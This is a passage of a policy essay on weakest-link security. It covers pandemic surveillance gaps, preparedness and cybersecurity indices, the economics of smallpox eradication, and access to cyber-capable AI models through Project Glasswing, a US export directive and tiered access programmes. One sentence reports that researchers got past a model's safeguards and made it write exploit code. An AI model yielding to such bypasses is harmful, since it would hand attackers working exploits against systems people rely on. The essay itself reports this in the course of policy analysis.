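Weak surveillance in countries with low scores left many deaths uncounted, which misled the early studies. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts for 2020 and 2021 with IHME's estimates of the true totals. High-income countries had recorded 74.6% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8%. If both had lost 300 people per 100,000, the official figures would have shown 224 per 100,000 in high-income countries and 26 in sub-Saharan Africa. The figures on ransomware in Africa have a similar bias.

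During an outbreak, the same lack of data can mislead other governments about where the danger is. High-income countries recorded 28.2% of their infections and sub-Saharan Africa 0.45%. If each infection in a new outbreak had the same chance of being detected, officials would notice the outbreak after about four infections on average in a rich country and about 220 in sub-Saharan Africa. With cases doubling every five days, detection in sub-Saharan Africa would come about a month later. This calculation is rough, because the rates are two-year averages for a disease that doctors already knew about, and a new one would be harder to recognise anywhere. Even so, a foreign government could see no reported cases during such a delay and wrongly conclude that travellers from the affected country were safe.

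### Suffering from an outbreak and exporting one

The COVID-19 studies mostly measure deaths in each country. The weakest-link argument is about how likely a country is to infect others, which can be very different. China officially reported fewer than 5,000 deaths in the first half of 2020, out of a population of 1.4 billion, yet the pandemic began there. The DRC has suffered terribly from Ebola in 2026 but has exported very few cases.

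Haider and colleagues came closest to the question of export, because they measured detection. But they studied how quickly countries found a virus that China had already reported, and they excluded China. In one suggestive case they describe, Lebanon and Israel reported their first infections on February 22, 2020, and contact tracing linked them to Iran rather than China. Iran had announced its first cases only three days earlier, so its outbreak had probably been spreading unnoticed. A country with weak surveillance could endanger its neighbours in this way, but one case can't show whether a preparedness score would have predicted it.

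A direct test would compare each country's score before a new outbreak with the number of infected people who left the country before officials detected the outbreak. Researchers would also have to adjust for how much people travel, since a remote district and a city with a busy airport can have equally poor laboratories. None of the validation studies does this. It would be difficult because few outbreaks spread widely and the worst surveillance systems miss outbreaks altogether.

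Some health agencies now measure how fast countries handle real outbreaks instead of counting laboratories and plans. Under the "7-1-7" target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete its first response within another seven. These times are closer to what other countries need to know. But a country that never notices its small outbreaks records no detection times for them, so it can look better prepared than it is.

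### African scores in 2026

The AHS Index (2026), an African version of the GHS Index, scores 54 countries. South Africa comes first with 62.8 and Equatorial Guinea last with 21.4. The average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. Detection and reporting improved most, by 20 points, according to the accompanying report, *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026). Data collection ended in January 2026, so the scores may not yet reflect the full effect of cuts in foreign aid.

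They also finished before anyone had identified that year's Ebola outbreak, which makes it a small test of the scores.

| Country | Score | Ebola in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 57.2 | One imported case |
| Uganda | 56.8 | 20 confirmed cases |
| Kenya | 51.8 | Nine cases |
| DRC | 42.1 | Over 12,300 confirmed cases |

The three countries that contained the virus all scored well above the DRC. But the DRC scored slightly above the African average and higher than 30 other countries, so a donor using the index to guess where the next disaster would begin would probably have looked elsewhere. Comparing the DRC with those three countries is also unfair, because the virus had spread in the DRC for weeks before anyone knew about it, and Ituri is a war zone. A national score also can't show differences within a country, such as a laboratory in Kinshasa being able to identify the virus when the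 one in Bunia could not.

The scores for laboratory security are far lower than the totals, averaging 14.9 for biosecurity, 18.2 for biosafety and 1.9 for oversight of research that someone could misuse. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) warns that laboratories are multiplying faster than the systems to keep them safe. Only eight countries track which facilities hold dangerous pathogens.

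The countries to worry about have both advanced laboratories and poor oversight. A very low biosecurity score alone does not make a country dangerous, because a country with no advanced laboratories has little to secure. Scores can also change faster than practice. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54 in five years. The index relies on public documents, so a new regulation can raise a score before anyone has enforced it.

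### Scores for cybersecurity

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. A country can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas: laws, technical bodies such as a national incident response team, strategies and agencies, training, and cooperation. Much of the information comes from governments' own answers to a questionnaire.

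In the 2020 edition of the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, the United States scored 100, and Britain and Saudi Arabia tied for second with 99.5. The 2024 edition replaced the ranking with five tiers. The average score was 65.7, and 46 of 194 countries reached the top tier. Rich countries generally did better, but Bangladesh, Rwanda and Tanzania also reached the top tier. The ITU reported that the average least developed country had reached the level many other developing countries were at in 2021.

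A country can score highly while individual organisations in it have very poor security. Before the WannaCry attack, England's NHS had an agency that inspected hospitals and sent out alerts, the kind of work the ITU counts, but the hospitals still had not installed the fix. The ITU's 2018 edition ranked Britain first in the world. In 2020, the year the United States received a perfect score, Russian hackers had compromised a SolarWinds software update. Both countries have many computers and many enemies, so these incidents don't prove the index wrong, but they show how little can be learned about a particular network from a country's laws and agencies.

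Nobody has tested the ITU index as thoroughly as COVID-19 tested the GHS Index, partly because cybersecurity has no equivalent of excess deaths, which governments can calculate from total deaths without knowing what caused them. Intrusions are counted only if someone notices them. If researchers compared ITU scores with recorded attacks, the best-prepared countries might well appear to suffer the most attacks because they detect and report more of them.

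Scans of the internet from outside, like Shadowserver's, avoid some of this bias. To compare countries fairly, researchers would calculate the percentage of scanned machines that have known flaws. South Africa has a large share of Africa's exposed vulnerabilities, but its typical machine might still be better protected than one in Burundi.

Even that would measure how easily attackers can get in, but not how far the harm would spread. Scores in the ITU's five areas would not have revealed the danger that Ukraine's M.E.Doc program posed to foreign companies.

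## Can better-defended countries cover for weaker ones?

The campaign to eradicate smallpox is the best precedent for strong countries protecting themselves by strengthening weak ones, although it came close to failing. In 1967 smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in developing countries. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home but kept vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back. Over the next ten years they helped poorer countries eliminate it too. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980.

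### Why smallpox eradication nearly failed

Eradication is a weakest-link good, because one country that still has the virus can reinfect the rest. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, estimates that it has been worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, in avoided infections and in vaccinations that nobody needs any more. If a benefit of B a year lasts for ever and the annual discount rate is r, it is worth B/r today. At a rate of 3%, that comes to

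$1.35 billion / 0.03 = $45 billion.

International donors spent about $100 million on the campaign, so the return was about 450 to 1. The countries that still had smallpox spent another $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, and counting their money would lower the ratio to about 150 to 1. But most of them would have spent nearly as much anyway. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on lessons for malaria, quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO campaign, as saying that few of them spent much more than they already had been on controlling the disease.

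Barrett asks why the countries with smallpox had not eliminated it themselves. A government might decide that eliminating a disease isn't worth the cost to its own people, even after every other country has succeeded. The others would then have to pay that government or force it to act, and the WHO has no power to force anyone. Smallpox was an easier case because India was willing to do its part. India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, as much as the United States did, for an extra cost of about $17 million. It had tried to eliminate smallpox alone and failed, as had many other poor countries, because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

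The donors had just as strong a reason to help. Eradication saved the United States $150 million a year. Those savings were worth about $5 billion, 50 times what all the donors spent, so the country would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid the whole bill. Yet the campaign was short of money throughout, and it met its needs only after Sweden and other countries gave more. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that it "very nearly failed". He thinks the United States may have hoped that others would pay, or felt that they should, since they would benefit too. Nobody opposed eradication, but its benefits were spread so thinly within each country that no group lobbied hard for it.

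Most defences against AI misuse offer donors a worse bargain than smallpox eradication did, because the spending never ends. Rich countries got their money back when they stopped vaccinating against smallpox, but banks can never stop fixing their software. Barrett makes a similar contrast with measles, which killed about 750,000 children a year in developing countries when he wrote. A rich country that had eliminated measles at home gained nothing directly by paying for partial control abroad, so its money was simply aid. Surveillance for new diseases falls somewhere in between, because it never ends either, but a donor whose own people have no immunity to a new virus gains from an earlier warning.

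Eradication is also rarely possible. Experts have assessed more than 90 infectious diseases since smallpox and found only seven other candidates, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. The campaign against one of them, polio, began in 1988 with the hope of finishing by 2000 but still hasn't finished.

### A remedy still has to arrive

Even a best-shot good such as a vaccine has to reach people. Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed at least 1.5 million people in 1967 because the weakest countries lacked a way to vaccinate enough of their people.

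The reproduction number shows how much delivery matters. If a vaccine works in a fraction v of the people who receive it and reaches a fraction d of the population, R falls to

R × (1 − vd).

Suppose R is 2.5 and the vaccine is 95% effective. A country that vaccinates 90% of its people lowers R to 0.36, and the outbreak ends. A country that vaccinates only 20% lowers R to about 2.0, so the outbreak keeps growing. At that coverage, even a perfect vaccine would leave R at 2.0, so further vaccine research abroad would barely help that country.

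Sometimes the remedy doesn't arrive at all. In January 2021 the head of the WHO said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, while the poorest countries had given 25 doses between them. Governments in the Global South had long expected something like this. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories in 2007, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on COVID-19 products so that more countries could make their own. These governments wanted an enforceable right to the remedy or the means to produce it, so that they wouldn't have to depend on generosity during an emergency.

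The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would give weaker countries some protection. Manufacturers that join its sharing system would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on how countries share samples and what they get in return, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it can take effect. It was still not in force in late 2026. The United States, where many of the most important manufacturers are based, left the negotiations in January 2025, so the treaty may not bind it.

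Software fixes are easier to share, because copies cost almost nothing and a supplier can often install them itself. When a company updates an online service, customers in Malawi and New York get the fix at the same time. In such cases a strong company can cover for a weakly defended country, but it can't protect a hospital that runs an unlicensed copy of Windows, or one that has switched off automatic updates because they might stop a scanner from working.

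### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, all American. They are Anthropic itself, nine other technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

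The programme could help countries that were not in it, because the partners' software is used almost everywhere. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. Once the maintainers had fixed the flaw, anyone who used OpenBSD could install the fix, even if they had never heard of the model.

By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, many in power, water, health care and communications, in over 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* gives the number of countries as 15, including India. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

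Choosing partners by the number of people who depend on them is sensible if there are only 200 places, but it favours large suppliers. In 2016, the maker of the tax program M.E.Doc would have looked like a minor candidate for help, because it served businesses in a country of fewer than 50 million people. NotPetya later reached companies worldwide through that program.

OpenAI made a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber soon after Mythos Preview. It gave the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified, according to Chatham House. OpenAI and Anthropic were now deciding who could defend themselves with the best tools, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

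### The June directive

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either version to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

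The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both versions off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA, which had been using Mythos, was also affected.

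Accounts of the reason for the order differ. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic believed the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests found the same abilities in weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the order took a defensive tool away from American allies without denying attackers the ability that had prompted it.

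The legal basis was also uncertain. An official told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether a foreigner who merely uses a model on its developer's servers has received an export. Export rules usually cover transfers of things like source code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. A court might agree that such use isn't an export, but a lawsuit would take far longer than the outage lasted.

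American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26 Lutnick let about 100 listed organisations use it without a licence, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, including the foreign ones.

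The outage may have done little direct harm, because many organisations take longer than 19 days to install a fix. It matters more as a precedent, since it showed that a country that builds its defences around an American model can lose access to it in an afternoon.

Access has widened since. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, and announced plans to build it into other companies' security tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers receive a list of flaws or an alert but cannot give the model other instructions, which leaves less opportunity for misuse. Such products could suit a weakly defended country better than direct access, because a hospital that bought one would not need staff who know how to run the model.

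In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

- **Defense Access** is for people who protect systems. Individuals can apply with a paid account and a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least weekly.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by attacking them. They need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence such as professional certificates or published work.
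- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

The first level is surprisingly open, but many trailing-edge organisations would still not meet its conditions. Murphy and Stone cite a survey in which most British businesses did not use two-factor authentication. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure operators don't need the third level. A foreign central bank that did need it would have to satisfy US officials as well as Anthropic.

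### What countries without a leading developer can do

One option for middle powers, which have some influence but no leading AI developer, is to align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for access to AI models. Nine days before the directive, Chatham House, a research institute in London, warned that this would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The directive confirmed this, since allies lost access along with everyone else.

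It preferred coordination. An existing network on AI risks, whose members include the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan, could share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host informal channels for emergencies. Middle powers could also negotiate as a bloc with the AI companies, because the companies want governments to trust them and want to avoid widespread disruption.

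Bargaining with the companies would not have helped in June, because Anthropic did not choose to cut off its foreign users. Only an agreement with the US government could have prevented the cutoff. The response teams are the stronger part of the proposal, since they would be useful whatever the US government decided.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a country combine several precautions so that it does not depend on any one of them. It would negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within its own borders, keep open-weight models as a fallback, pool resources with its neighbours, train specialists and attend to basic security. They think almost no state can afford to train a frontier model, because the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for five years, a country that can just afford to compete today would need 32 to 525 times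 as much money to keep up.

No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski find this fallback more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed politically. Its lag of a few months behind the leading models matters less to a defender than it seems, because most criminals will be using open-weight models too, and a ministry that searches its own systems with the same model has a good chance of finding the flaws those criminals would find. The fallback is much less adequate against a foreign intelligence agency with a better model.

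Even these options are remote for most of the world. Chatham House reports concern that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security. This concern resembles the complaint about vaccines. A place in Glasswing doesn't resolve it, because the company or its government can withdraw that place. But an enforceable right to a dangerous model is harder to justify than a right to a vaccine, because the model can also be used to do harm, such as stealing from a hospital. A developer that gave Mythos 5 to every government would be giving it to some that attack their neighbours or their own citizens.

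### Whom withholding delays

Restricting access to an AI model is justified only if it prevents enough harmful use to outweigh the harm to the defenders it excludes. In Commey's mathematical model of July 2026, how much it prevents depends on how quickly groups find substitutes. A group that finds them at a rate of λ per year has probability e^(−λt) of still having none after t years. That probability also equals how much the group would have gained if the AI model had been published at the start.

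With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) have a 39% chance of still being without the capability after one year, and ordinary defenders (λ = 0.70) have a 50% chance. Publication would therefore help the defenders more than those attackers. But an opportunistic attacker, who has no realistic way to find a substitute, has a λ close to zero and would gain almost the full capability from publication. Withholding can therefore be right even when it delays defenders more than it delays the most skilled attackers, if there are enough opportunists and they would do enough harm. Commey compares four release policies and finds that each comes out best under some assumptions.

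Weakly defended countries have the most reason to worry about opportunists, because an attacker with little skill is more likely to succeed there. Their defenders also wait longest for access to withheld AI capabilities, so withholding could help or hurt these countries more than any others.

Glasswing resembles a policy that Commey calls a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model before the public does. The head start is real only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose they take 1/μ years on average, the attackers take 1/λ, and the window lasts τ years. If the first two times are independent and follow the model's exponential distribution, the chance that a defender is ready in time is

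μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The table uses the paper's rate of 0.95 for attackers. The other numbers are invented.

| Average time to put protection in place | Six-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 1 year | 32% | 50% |
| 2 years | 18% | 33% |

A longer window helps slow defenders only up to a point. Those who need two years on average would have just a 34% chance of being ready in time even if the developer never released the model, because attackers would usually find a substitute first.

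The rates are guesses, and the attackers' rate may well be too low. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models tend to follow a few months later. If attackers waited six months on average, the best-prepared defenders' chance with a six-month window would fall from 74% to 63%. Measuring the defenders' wait would be at least as useful, and a developer could do this by asking both its partners and the organisations it has left out how long they take to install a fix.

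### People to apply the fixes

Giving weakly defended countries access to a model helps them little if they have nobody to act on the flaws it finds. Anthropic, like Pesoli and colleagues, no longer considers finding flaws the bottleneck. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers using AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

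Discovering more software flaws can even make a poorly staffed office less safe. If a ministry has 2,000 old machines and each takes a technician half an hour to update, one complete round takes 1,000 hours, so a single technician can manage about two rounds a year. If AI leads suppliers to issue urgent fixes every month, the ministry needs six technicians to keep up. With only one, it falls further behind each month, and attackers can use every published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Automatic updates would remove most of this work, but the ministry would first have to replace software that no longer receives them.

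The smallpox campaign gives some reason for hope. Henderson wrote that many countries already had health workers who were achieving very little, and that a comparatively small effort could mobilise them. How the money was used seems to have mattered more than the amount. This may be harder to repeat in cybersecurity, because a good technician in a poor country can often earn far more by working for a foreign company, and donors would have to help pay salaries year after year.

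Donors have so far paid for only a small part of the extra help poorer countries need to prepare for pandemics. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that these countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional outside money. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, or around 8% of the additional money needed for one year. The United States has since cut much of the aid that used to pay for disease surveillance.

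Money for cybersecurity has often come after the damage. The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million in 2023 to strengthen its systems, a year after ransomware had disabled the finance ministry. USAID, which also supported cybersecurity projects abroad, no longer exists. AI companies have added funding, including a $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August. That fund consists of credits for using Anthropic's models, which a ministry can't use to pay technicians.
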